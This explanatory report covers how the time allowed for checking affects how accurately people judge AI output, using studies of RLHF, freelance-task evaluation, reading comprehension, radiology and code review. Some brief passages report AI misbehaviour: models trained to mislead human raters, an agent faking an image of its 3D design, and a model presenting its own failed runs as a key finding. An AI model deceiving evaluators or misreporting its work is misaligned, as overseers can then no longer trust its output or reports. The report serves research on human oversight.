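# Verification Time and Effort as the Hidden Variable in Evaluator Accuracy

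## What evaluator accuracy means and why the time allowed matters

In human evaluation of AI output, people decide whether something an AI system produced, such as an answer to a question, a computer program, a floor plan or a research report, is correct or good enough to use. The person who decides is called an evaluator (the literature also uses "rater" and "judge"), and an AI system doing the same job is called an automated judge. AI companies rely on these decisions when training models, testing them and using their work, so it matters how often the decisions are right.

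Some evidence suggests that evaluators make more mistakes as AI output grows longer, more complex and more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people given three to ten minutes per judgement accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback than before. But this result covers only judgements made within those limits. Someone who misjudges a program in ten minutes might get it right in an hour or might never get it right, and accuracy measured at ten minutes doesn't show which.

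### Why developers need people to judge AI output

Training is one reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating those people, rate highly. The model writes two answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the usual formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is then

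P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally the developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

In that last step, the reward model stands in for people, because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much. If evaluators repeatedly make the same mistake, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, the reward model learns it, and training then pushes the original model towards answers that trigger it. Collecting the human choices is also the bottleneck of the process, which gives developers a reason to limit the time spent on each one.

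Testing can also require an evaluator. A multiple-choice exam can be graded from an answer key, but most paid work has none. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and had people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that helped create the index, built a cheaper automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judge then scored a newer model, GPT-5.5, as having completed 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators put the figure at 6.25%. In one project, the model had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D design, which an evaluator could catch only by opening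 the 3D file and looking at the actual shape.

The remaining reason is that when an AI system writes code or research, someone has to decide whether to rely on it. There will probably be more of this work to review, since leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Mistakes in such work can be hard to see. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave several models tasks that its own staff do. GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the write-up would have mistaken the failures for a real finding. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check the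 experiment's settings, which takes time.

### Scoring the evaluator

Measuring evaluators' accuracy requires outputs whose correctness is already established. The answer treated as true is called the reference label (many papers write "gold label"). It usually comes from experts, from groups of people working without a time limit, or from exhaustive tests. Wen and colleagues used two datasets, one with labels from groups and one with labels from tests. In the first, three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question about a long passage. In the second, each programming problem had an average of 34 small tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Labels of this quality cost too much for routine use, so faster evaluators do the routine work.

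Evaluator accuracy is the share of an evaluator's judgements that match the reference labels. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as right.

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 do not. She accepts 54 of the working programs and 16 of the broken ones. Her judgement matches the label for those 54 and for the 24 broken programs she rejects, so her accuracy is 78%. Her false positive rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%.

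Accuracy can be high even when the false positive rate is also high, because accuracy depends on the mix of working and faulty programs. An evaluator who accepts everything scores 60% on this batch and would score 90% on a batch from a better model in which 90 of the 100 programs work. His false positive rate is 100% both times. Accuracy can therefore rise from one model to the next even if the evaluator catches no faulty programs, so it is worth asking for the false positive rate whenever someone quotes an accuracy.

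Reference labels also contain errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, had experts compare work from their own occupations. The experts took over an hour per comparison on average and still agreed only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is presumably taste rather than error, since they also weighed style and layout. But even on questions with a definite answer, an evaluator who never errs will score only 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong.

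### Two readings of a fall in accuracy

An evaluator's checking budget is the time, tools, expertise and pay available for one judgement. In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues asked trained evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes comparing an AI agent's work with a professional's version of the same project. The evaluators had the client's brief and a viewer for dozens of file types. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Changing any part of the checking budget might change the verdicts, so a statement that "evaluators are 80% accurate" is incomplete unless it also gives the budget.

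Suppose evaluators score 78% on an older model's output and 63% on a newer model's, under the same budget. What explains the difference?

One interpretation, which this report calls the ceiling reading, is that people can no longer judge whether this kind of work is correct, and that these evaluators could not detect the newer model's errors even with more time.

On the other reading, which I'll call the time reading, people can still tell correct work from incorrect work but need longer to do it, so a time budget that used to be enough no longer is. Mazeika and colleagues expected something like this for their own test. They wrote that twenty minutes was ample for most projects because AI agents' work often had glaring errors, and they thought the time needed would increase as the work improved. Their evaluators could stop and fail a project on finding one critical flaw. Once the glaring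 flaws are gone, an evaluator has to go through everything before she can accept the work or find what is wrong with it. The increase in time was a forecast, however, and they did not measure how accuracy changes with time.

It matters whether evaluators lack time or ability, because the remedies differ. If they lack time, a developer can get better judgements by paying for more hours. If more time would not help, the developer needs better-qualified evaluators, better tools or some form of scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well unaided.

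A study could show a ceiling on accuracy only for particular evaluators with particular tools, who would not reach the right answers however long they tried. It could not show that the outputs were impossible to check, because researchers can compute accuracy only once people or tests have established the right answers, whatever effort that took. Accuracy figures therefore exclude outputs that nobody knows how to label.

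### A worked example with an accuracy curve

The two readings become easier to compare as curves. An accuracy curve gives evaluator accuracy as a function of checking time, for a given kind of output, evaluator and set of tools. The ceiling is the accuracy that the curve approaches as checking time grows without limit. For a yes/no judgement, a simple curve with these features is

A(t) = c − (c − 0.5)e^(−t/k),

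where t is the number of minutes the evaluator spends, c is the ceiling and k sets how slowly accuracy climbs. At t = 0 the formula gives 0.5, the score of someone tossing a coin. After k minutes the evaluator has covered just under two thirds of the distance from 0.5 to the ceiling, and after another k minutes just under two thirds of what was left. A large k means slow checking.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the older model's output has a ceiling c of 0.95 and k = 3. With three minutes per judgement, accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45 × e^(−1), or 78%. Accuracy on the newer model's output is 63% at three minutes, which could happen in two ways. In the "slower checking" case, the ceiling stays at 0.95 and k triples to 9. In the "lower ceiling" case, k stays at 3 and the ceiling drops to 0.70.

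| Output | c | k | At 3 min | At 10 min | At 30 min | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.95 | 3 | 78% | 93% | 95% | 6.6 min |
| Newer model, slower checking | 0.95 | 9 | 63% | 80% | 93% | 19.8 min |
| Newer model, lower ceiling | 0.70 | 3 | 63% | 69% | 70% | never |

A researcher who tests only at three minutes sees accuracy fall from 78% to 63% and cannot tell which of the lower two rows applies. Recruiting more evaluators would not help, because the two cases differ by about a tenth of a percentage point at that time limit, and a tiny adjustment to k would remove even that difference. A ceiling of 80% with k at about 5.4 also gives 63% at three minutes. Some value of k fits any ceiling above 63%, so a measurement at one time limit cannot determine the whole curve.

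With a 30-minute limit, accuracy in the two cases differs by 23 points, and a few dozen judgements would usually be enough to tell them apart. With a six-minute limit, the gap is only five points (72% for the slower-checking case and 67% for the lower-ceiling case), and the sampling error on 250 judgements is about three points either way. A study that doubled the time limit and found only a small improvement could therefore easily mistake slow checking for a ceiling.

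The last column of the table is about cost. The cost of a sound judgement is the least spending on checking that reaches a stated target accuracy. If the only thing to buy is the evaluator's time, it follows from solving the curve for t. For a target a below the ceiling,

t = k × ln((c − 0.5)/(c − a)).

With c = 0.95 and a = 0.90, the logarithm is ln 9, about 2.2, which gives 6.6 minutes when k = 3 and 19.8 minutes when k = 9. At a dollar a minute, 10,000 judgements at 90% accuracy cost about $66,000 for the older output and $198,000 for the newer. In the lower-ceiling case, the target lies above the ceiling, so the formula has no solution and this evaluator cannot reach the target in any amount of time. A specialist, or the same person with better tools, would have a different curve, perhaps with a higher ceiling, so "never" in the table applies to one evaluator and one set of tools. The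 full cost of a sound judgement is the cost of the cheapest combination of evaluator, tools and time that reaches the target, if one exists.

The target accuracy matters nearly as much as the accuracy curve. A similar quantity appears in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), which treats a document as a list of claims and calculates how many a reader must check before trusting the whole. Suppose every document has ten claims, and half the documents are entirely sound while the other half contain two false claims each. A reader who checks five claims and finds nothing wrong can be at least 80% sure that the document is sound. To be 90% sure, she must check seven. This model assumes that she never errs about a claim she checks, so enough checking always brings certainty. The accuracy curve allows for such errors, so it can level off below certainty.

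The curve comes from psychology, where researchers have long studied how accuracy rises with response time in quick choices, such as naming the middle letter in a row of five. These choices are rather different from an evaluator's judgements. Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, use the same formula for tasks with two possible answers, but include a delay before accuracy starts to rise above chance. For an evaluator, that delay would correspond to the time it takes to read the material. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews this literature and warns that averages from a single condition are "only a snapshot of performance". Researchers usually address this by imposing several deadlines and fitting the curve. Three deadlines can be enough to describe it mathematically, and five to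 eight are common. In one experiment that Heitz describes, people with low and high working memory levelled off at about the same accuracy but differed in how fast they got there, which a single deadline could not have revealed.

Those deadlines ran from 200 to 700 milliseconds. A person debugging a program for half an hour may not follow the same curve, so the curve here is an illustration, not a law fitted to evaluators' results. A programmer may learn nothing for 20 minutes and then find the bug, which would make the curve a step. A persuasive wrong answer may push accuracy below 50%, which the formula does not allow, and a tired evaluator may get worse with time. The argument about a single time limit holds for any two curves that happen to meet at the chosen limit and diverge afterwards, whether or not they follow the formula.

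## How accuracy changes with the time allowed

To find out whether evaluators lack time or ability, a researcher has to change the time limit and measure accuracy again. Ideally, the researcher assigns the limits at random, so that the groups are similar and judge equally hard material. A large difference in accuracy then almost certainly comes from the limit. Few researchers have done this with people judging AI output. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering questions about a long story or reading a hospital scan.

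### Ten minutes or thirty

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to play a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer. The company had contaminated the town's water and would deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had either ten or thirty minutes to write an essay defending their decision. In a pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, about twice the shorter limit.

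The experiment also varied when participants could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and loaded with all seven documents. Some could use it throughout, some only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Afterwards, everyone rated each document's relevance, its trustworthiness and which side it took, with only the titles as reminders. Zhi and colleagues scored these ratings against answers fixed in advance. Judging a source differs somewhat from judging an AI system's work, but in both cases a verdict is compared with a reference label.

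Averaged over the four kinds of access, participants got 35% of the ratings right with ten minutes and 43% with thirty. The F statistic compares the variation that the time limit accounts for with the ordinary variation between people, and here F(1, 381) = 23.29. If the limit made no difference, F would be around 1, and a value this high would turn up by chance in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The gap was about half a standard deviation, and the limit accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in scores once the other factors were set aside. Participants also judged whether eight statements about the case were right or wrong, and their average accuracy on these rose from 51% to 57% with the longer limit.

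Part of the gain probably came from reading more documents rather than judging each one better. People with thirty minutes opened more of the seven documents, and an unread document counted as a wrong answer, as did "I don't know". An evaluator who runs out of time halfway through a report has the same problem. There is also some doubt about the comparison itself, because Zhi and colleagues state that they assigned chatbot access at random but are less explicit about the time limit. The longer sessions paid $8 and the shorter ones $4. If people knew this when they signed up, the two groups may have differed from the start.

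The chatbot did not make the ratings more accurate, and it seems to have made the trustworthiness ratings less accurate. Among people with thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout rated trustworthiness correctly for 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for those who never had it. The chatbot users did about as well as people who had no chatbot and only ten minutes (35.3%). Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot users paid less attention to who had written each document. They also advise caution, because the effect was modest and the other groups' scores fell in between.

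Access to the chatbot also changed how much the extra twenty minutes helped. The essay score counts valid arguments and references to the documents, minus errors. Without a chatbot, it rose from 2.75 to 5.76. For people who had the chatbot only at the beginning, it rose from 3.80 to 4.51, so they outscored the group without a chatbot only when time was short. However, people without the chatbot wrote longer and more one-sided essays when given more time, with the average gap between arguments for and against the offer growing from 2.49 to 4.41.

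### Seconds spent looking at AI images

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with AI output. Over 50,000 people online gave nearly 750,000 answers about whether an image was a real photograph or AI-generated. The researchers used 149 photographs and 450 generated images, which they had picked from more than 3,000 to exclude the obvious fakes. They randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen.

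Participants were right 72% of the time when they had one second to view an image, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at about five seconds, so the later gains came from the generated images, where a longer look can reveal a malformed hand or a shadow that doesn't fit the object casting it.

Random guessing would score 50%, so participants gained 22 points in the first second and ten more over the next nineteen. The simple exponential curve cannot reproduce this. If it has a ceiling of 83% and passes through 72% at one second, it almost reaches the ceiling by five seconds, when participants were at only 77%. This is probably because people recognize some fakes at once and need ten or twenty seconds for others, so average accuracy climbs fast and then slowly. A batch of AI-written programs would presumably show the same pattern,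 since some bugs are obvious and others are hard to find. So if doubling a time limit adds only two or three points, the next doubling may well add two or three more.

Deciding where a picture came from is a narrow task, though, and similar experiments on AI-written text or code are hard to find. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) comes close. Its participants checked a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions for errors, and the answers varied in length. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the experiment could not separate the effects of length and time. The paper recommends that future studies set time limits, or at least record reading time.

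### Skimming and reading in full

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the source of Wen and colleagues' questions about long passages, shows a much larger effect. Pang and colleagues wanted multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer reliably by skimming, so they had people try every question under two conditions. In the timed condition, five people each read the question and its four options with no time limit, then had 40 seconds to skim or search a passage of up to 6,000 words and five more seconds to answer. In the untimed condition, three to five people read the whole passage before answering. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers, who had all passed a reading test.

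The timed readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The untimed readers agreed with the reference label 91.2% of the time.

That 43-point gap is bigger than it would be for ordinary questions. Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a $1.20 bonus for every clear question that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers got right, so the writers looked for questions on which skimming fails. The untimed readers' votes also helped set the reference labels, which raises their measured accuracy slightly. To check whether this mattered, Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. The majority answer was right on 93.5% of them, so the high untimed score doesn't depend on readers being scored against labels they helped set.

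On about half of the questions, most of the timed readers had answered incorrectly. The new readers' majority vote was right on 89.1% of these questions, compared with 97.0% of the rest. They were therefore somewhat harder, but ordinary readers could answer most of them after reading the passage, which someone who saw only the timed results might not have expected.

The timed readers also improved while the limit stayed at 45 seconds, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Unless the questions became easier, this 19-point gain came from practice, probably because the readers had worked out better ways to search. An accuracy curve drawn from beginners would have been out of date within a few rounds.

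Including bonuses, a timed answer cost about 33 cents and an untimed one about 73 cents. The untimed answers cost less than one might expect because each untimed reader spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage but answered 20 questions about it. Someone with a single question would have had to pay for the whole reading.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) later reused these questions with two options each and a somewhat longer time limit. People did slightly worse when the wrong option had tempted people who read the full text than when it had fooled the 45-second readers. The researchers had expected the opposite. This may mean that the mistakes people make in a rush are partly different from those they make when they have time to look, and easier to correct.

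### Experts in a hurry

In 2015 the radiologist Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of hurrying on specialists, who might be less sensitive to a time limit than crowdworkers. They measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report on a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed. The five made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

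The direction of the effect is clear enough, but its size is uncertain with only 60 scans on each side. The figures are compatible with a true increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the study having only five radiologists. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the normal workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a review by Muroff and Berlin, who found that many papers on the question also rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

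These radiologists had to read faster than they were used to, so a colleague who has always read quickly might lose less accuracy. Evaluators of AI output are often rushed in the same way, because someone else sets their time limit.

### Why extra time brings smaller gains

Heitz traces psychologists' work on speed and accuracy in quick choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by speed. Evidence accumulation is the leading explanation today for why slower choices are more accurate. As *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* describes it, a person gradually gathers evidence for each option and chooses the first one whose evidence reaches a threshold. People decide faster but make more errors when the threshold is lower.

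*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* reports an experiment in which rats watched lights flash at two ports, one on the left and one on the right. One port held a reward, and each flash had a 75% chance of appearing on that side. The rats could choose a port whenever they liked, and most were more accurate when they waited longer.

An ideal chooser would keep a running tally of the flashes. Before the first flash the odds are even. A flash on the left is three times as likely if the reward is on the left as if it is on the right, so it triples the odds in favour of the left, and a flash on the right divides them by three. Flashes on opposite sides cancel out, so only the lead matters. A lead of one flash gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of being right, and a lead of two gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The chooser decides in advance how big a lead to wait for, and that lead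 is the threshold.

| Lead required before choosing | Average number of flashes watched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 96% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 99% |

Each step up takes a little over two extra flashes. The first step raises accuracy by 15 points, the next by about six and the last by about two. The gains shrink because an extra flash can improve a decision only by helping to overturn a wrong answer, and the larger the lead, the less often the answer is wrong.

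In this example accuracy would eventually reach 100%, because every flash is new evidence. An evaluator can run out of new evidence, since rereading a persuasive paragraph doesn't add any. Evidence can also mislead. If the flashes favoured the empty port in one trial out of ten, and the chooser couldn't tell which trials those were, accuracy could never exceed 90%, however long the chooser watched. The available evidence therefore limits how accurate an evaluator can become, and the time needed to get near that limit depends on how quickly the evidence arrives.

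Time can also change the standard that people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering went by the wording of the rule more often than people who had to answer within four seconds. A rule's wording and its purpose can support different answers, so neither group was simply more accurate. If something similar happens with AI output, evaluators with different time limits may disagree partly because they are applying different standards.

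### Why logged time misleads

Software often records how long each judgement took, but using these logs in place of an experiment can give a false picture of how time affects accuracy. Suppose an evaluator collects clues, as in the rat's task, and always stops when one answer is ahead by two. On easy items each clue is right 90% of the time, so she needs 2.4 clues on average and 99% of her verdicts are correct. On hard items each clue is right only 60% of the time, so she needs 3.8 clues and 69% of her verdicts are correct. Time and accuracy are therefore negatively correlated in her log, even though more time would have helped her. If she had waited for a lead of four on the hard items, she would have used about 13 clues and been right 84% of the time.

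Even when all the items are equally hard, the log may show no link between time and accuracy. Someone who always stops on reaching 90% confidence will be right 90% of the time, whether they needed two clues or twenty. This may be why AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports almost identical times for scans with and without errors. In a comparison involving 27 CT exams, radiologists spent 25.8 minutes on the scans they got wrong and 25.0 minutes on the others. This is consistent with the double-speed experiment, in which the radiologists had to stop earlier than they would have chosen to. Lazic, who presented the comparison, also noted that interruptions and templates affect the recorded times.

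Logs from very similar tasks can even show opposite relationships between response time and accuracy. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), people were slowest when they mistook a real face for a fake and quickest when they correctly spotted a fake, apparently because some of the fakes were poor. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users scored close to chance on their fastest answers and better on their slower ones. The highest-scoring users also tended to take longer over a session, but they may have been more careful in general, in which case forcing the other users to wait would not necessarily have produced the same scores.

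That problem also affects the best observational study, *Computed tomographic colonography*, which examined 4,862 colon scans that radiologists read to find polyps. Writing up a polyp takes extra time, so the study compared radiologists by the time they spent on scans they called normal. Those who spent longer on these scans found more polyps overall, with about 1% more detection for each 16% of extra time. However, the slower readers may have been better trained or more conscientious. The average reading time was also twice as long at one of the two centres as at the other.

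The verdict on an AI answer can also affect how long the rating takes. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), raters with a relevant education scored AI answers to climate questions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Favourable ratings were quicker than unfavourable ones, partly because a score of 1 or 2 opened a form on which the rater had to say what was wrong. The form can't be the whole explanation, since a 5 was also quicker than a 3, for which no form appeared. Perhaps the good answers were easier to judge, or perhaps raters who noticed something odd stopped to think about it. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that raters in a hurry approve too readily or that more time would make them stricter.

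The instructions also kept judgements short. Raters could look something up quickly, but were told to choose "I don't know" rather than research further, so we can't tell from the log what an hour of research would have revealed. Under different rules the pattern could easily reverse. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators could fail a project as soon as they found one critical flaw, so we would expect quick rejections and slow approvals.

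### The size and shape of the effect

The studies that set a time limit, rather than just recording the time taken, all found fewer errors with more time. They measured different things, so the simplest comparison is the share of errors that the extra time removed.

| Study and task | Change in time | Errors with less time | Errors with more time | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues, rating sources | 10 to 30 minutes | 65% | 57% | 12% |
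| Kamali and colleagues, spotting AI images | 1 to 20 seconds | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues, major misses on CT scans | half the normal time to normal | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| Pang and colleagues, questions on long passages | 45 seconds to no limit | 52% | 9% | 83% |

Extra time helped most where the shorter limit had made it impossible to do the job properly. Nobody can read a long story in 45 seconds, but a viewer can see most of what is in a picture in one second. The small gain in the council experiment may be partly because participants used their thirty minutes to write an essay and rated the sources only afterwards. For an evaluator of AI output, the effect of a time limit therefore depends on how long it takes to go through the work once. A ten-minute limit that is ample for a paragraph is far too short for a large program.

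Only the image experiment measured accuracy at more than two time limits. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then slowly, as evidence accumulation predicts, and was still rising at twenty seconds. The other three studies have two points each, enough to show that accuracy rises but not where it levels off. The untimed readers of QuALITY probably came closest to a ceiling, at a little over 90%, and some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect mistakes in the labels.

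On this evidence, a low score under a single short time limit is a poor reason to conclude that people cannot judge the work. The longest sessions in these experiments lasted about an hour, and the material was short enough to get through in that time. No one has yet measured how accuracy changes with time for AI-written programs and research reports that take a day to go through, so we don't know how long people would need to judge them.

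## Output length and the cost of checking in full

A time limit is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the work. Ten minutes gives an evaluator 12 seconds per line for a 50-line program but only 1.2 seconds per line for a 500-line program. Accuracy probably depends on the time spent on each line, sentence or page, and checking the whole work takes that time multiplied by the number of lines, sentences or pages.

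Few researchers have measured how the time needed to check AI output in full depends on its length, but software engineers have studied this for human-written code for decades. Their employers pay them to review one another's code and want to know how fast they should do it.

### How fast people can check code

Michael Fagan of IBM made code reading a formal procedure in 1976. The procedure had separate stages for planning, an overview, preparation, the inspection itself, rework and follow-up, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) sets out the usual advice, which is to go through 100 to 200 lines an hour and stop after two hours, because people become less careful.

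The same paper gives two sets of measurements of how many errors inspectors found at different speeds, one by Basili and Perricone and one by Russell. The last column below is the speed multiplied by the errors found per line.

| Measured by | Lines per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
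| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

In both sets, inspectors who read more slowly found more errors in the same amount of code. Russell's inspectors found about the same number of errors per hour at every speed, so a manager who tracked that rate would have seen nothing wrong with reading 750 lines an hour. But inspectors at that speed found only about a fifth as many errors per thousand lines as those who read 150 lines an hour. The steady hourly rate also means that the number of errors found in the same code rose almost in proportion to the time spent on it. If the inspectors had already been finding nearly all the errors they could, slowing down from 450 lines an hour to 150 would have turned up only a few more.

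Basili and Perricone's figures suggest that the gains from reading more slowly shrink at slower speeds. Going from 150 lines an hour to 50 took three times as long but turned up only a third more errors. Their error figure for 200 lines an hour is half the one for 150, a large drop for a small change in speed, so something else probably differed, such as the quality of the code. Teams may also slow down when they expect many errors, in which case slow reading would coincide with more errors even if it didn't help find them.

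Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed part of this problem by allowing for differences in programmers' ability. Their data came from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of programs, review their own designs and code, and log their time and mistakes at every step. Across two datasets of 371 and 246 programs, review speed still affected the share of defects found after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for ability and other factors. People who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

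Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), uses the same kind of data. People who reviewed their code faster than 200 lines an hour found 42% to 44% of the defects, depending on the dataset, while slower reviewers found 52% to 55%. In design reviews, faster reviewers found 48% to 50% and slower ones found 57% to 67%, although the difference in one dataset could have been due to chance. Each extra hour of review per thousand lines of code was associated with finding another two to four percentage points of the defects.

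That is a much smaller effect than Russell's. One possible reason is that these programmers were checking their own work, and a person who misunderstood the problem while writing the program may still misunderstand it while reading. Whether a reviewer stayed under 200 lines an hour also explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between code reviews, and many reviews caught either every defect or none. Paulk found no particular speed at which reviews started to work.

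Paulk also examined 162 team inspections from a project maintaining a high-reliability system, where the result was reversed. Fast inspections caught 72% of the defects and slower ones 61%, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. He suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered.

The results from NASA are mixed as well. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) draws on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. Inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. But the gap came from inspections before 1995. In the later ones the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and only 23 of those inspections had kept to the recommended pace, too few to detect a modest effect. Overall, inspections at the recommended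 pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports the largest contrast, which comes from a single organisation. Programmers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, and colleagues who then inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the colleagues were also reading code they hadn't written. Who reviews the code may matter more than how fast they read it. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an experiment in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the procedure made almost no difference.

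On balance, slower reading seems to find more errors, though how many more varies greatly with the reader and the code. Even at the recommended speeds, people missed a third to a half of the defects in their own work. The true share was probably larger, because these figures leave out defects that no one ever found.

People often read much faster than advised. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) covered about 630 lines an hour, which the paper describes as high but consistent with industry experience. The rate was high partly because the count included blank lines and comments, and because the inspectors used checklists that directed them to particular parts of the code.

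Differences in thoroughness may help explain why people disagree about whether code review works. At IBM, formal inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines in one system and unit tests (small automatic tests of single parts) found 8, so inspection accounted for 82% of the total. Yet a study at Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *The End of Code Review* cites the Microsoft study in arguing that AI coding agents can replace human reviewers. But most companies now use a much lighter review, in which a colleague looks over each change before it goes into the program. Poor results from a light review don't show that people would miss the same bugs in a slow one.

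People also seem to do worse when they have a lot to read at once, as they do with long programs. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a review-tool vendor's account of its own study, defects found per line dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. Barnard and Price reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when the pieces of code were smaller. An evaluator who needs ten hours for a program should therefore probably spread them over at least five sittings, so the delay will be longer than ten hours.

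### Judging a long text in pieces

Splitting a long text into pieces can make it more manageable to evaluate. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything it says. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles and averaged a little over 200 words each. Evaluators usually read the whole summary and give it a single rating. Krishna and colleagues instead split each summary into short pieces, mostly clauses, and had three people mark each piece as faithful or not. The summary's score was the share of pieces marked faithful.

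This made the evaluators' scores much more alike. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between people judging the same story summary fell from 18.5 points to 6.8. For the biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The improvement was smaller (11.7 to 9.3) when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the article, perhaps because an evaluator can confirm a copied phrase just by finding it in the source.

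Higher agreement doesn't show that the annotators were more accurate, because three people can make the same mistake about a clause, and Krishna and colleagues had no reference labels to score them against. Some of the improvement also comes from averaging many yes/no answers, which smooths out individual slips. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so whole-summary ratings seem to have been noisy rather than wrong on average.

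Judging every clause takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each evaluator judge only a random half of them. The resulting scores ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as a full check. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89, which means that, leaving ties aside, they agree on about 94% of pairs. But scores varied more between evaluators as the share of clauses fell.

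Checking a random sample of clauses shows roughly how much of a text is right, but not whether all of it is right. Suppose a summary has 40 clauses and one is false, so its true score is 97.5%. An evaluator who checks 20 clauses at random will give it either 95% or 100%, both close to the true score. But half the time she will not check the false clause, so she can score the summary accurately and still miss a serious error, such as a wrong drug dose.

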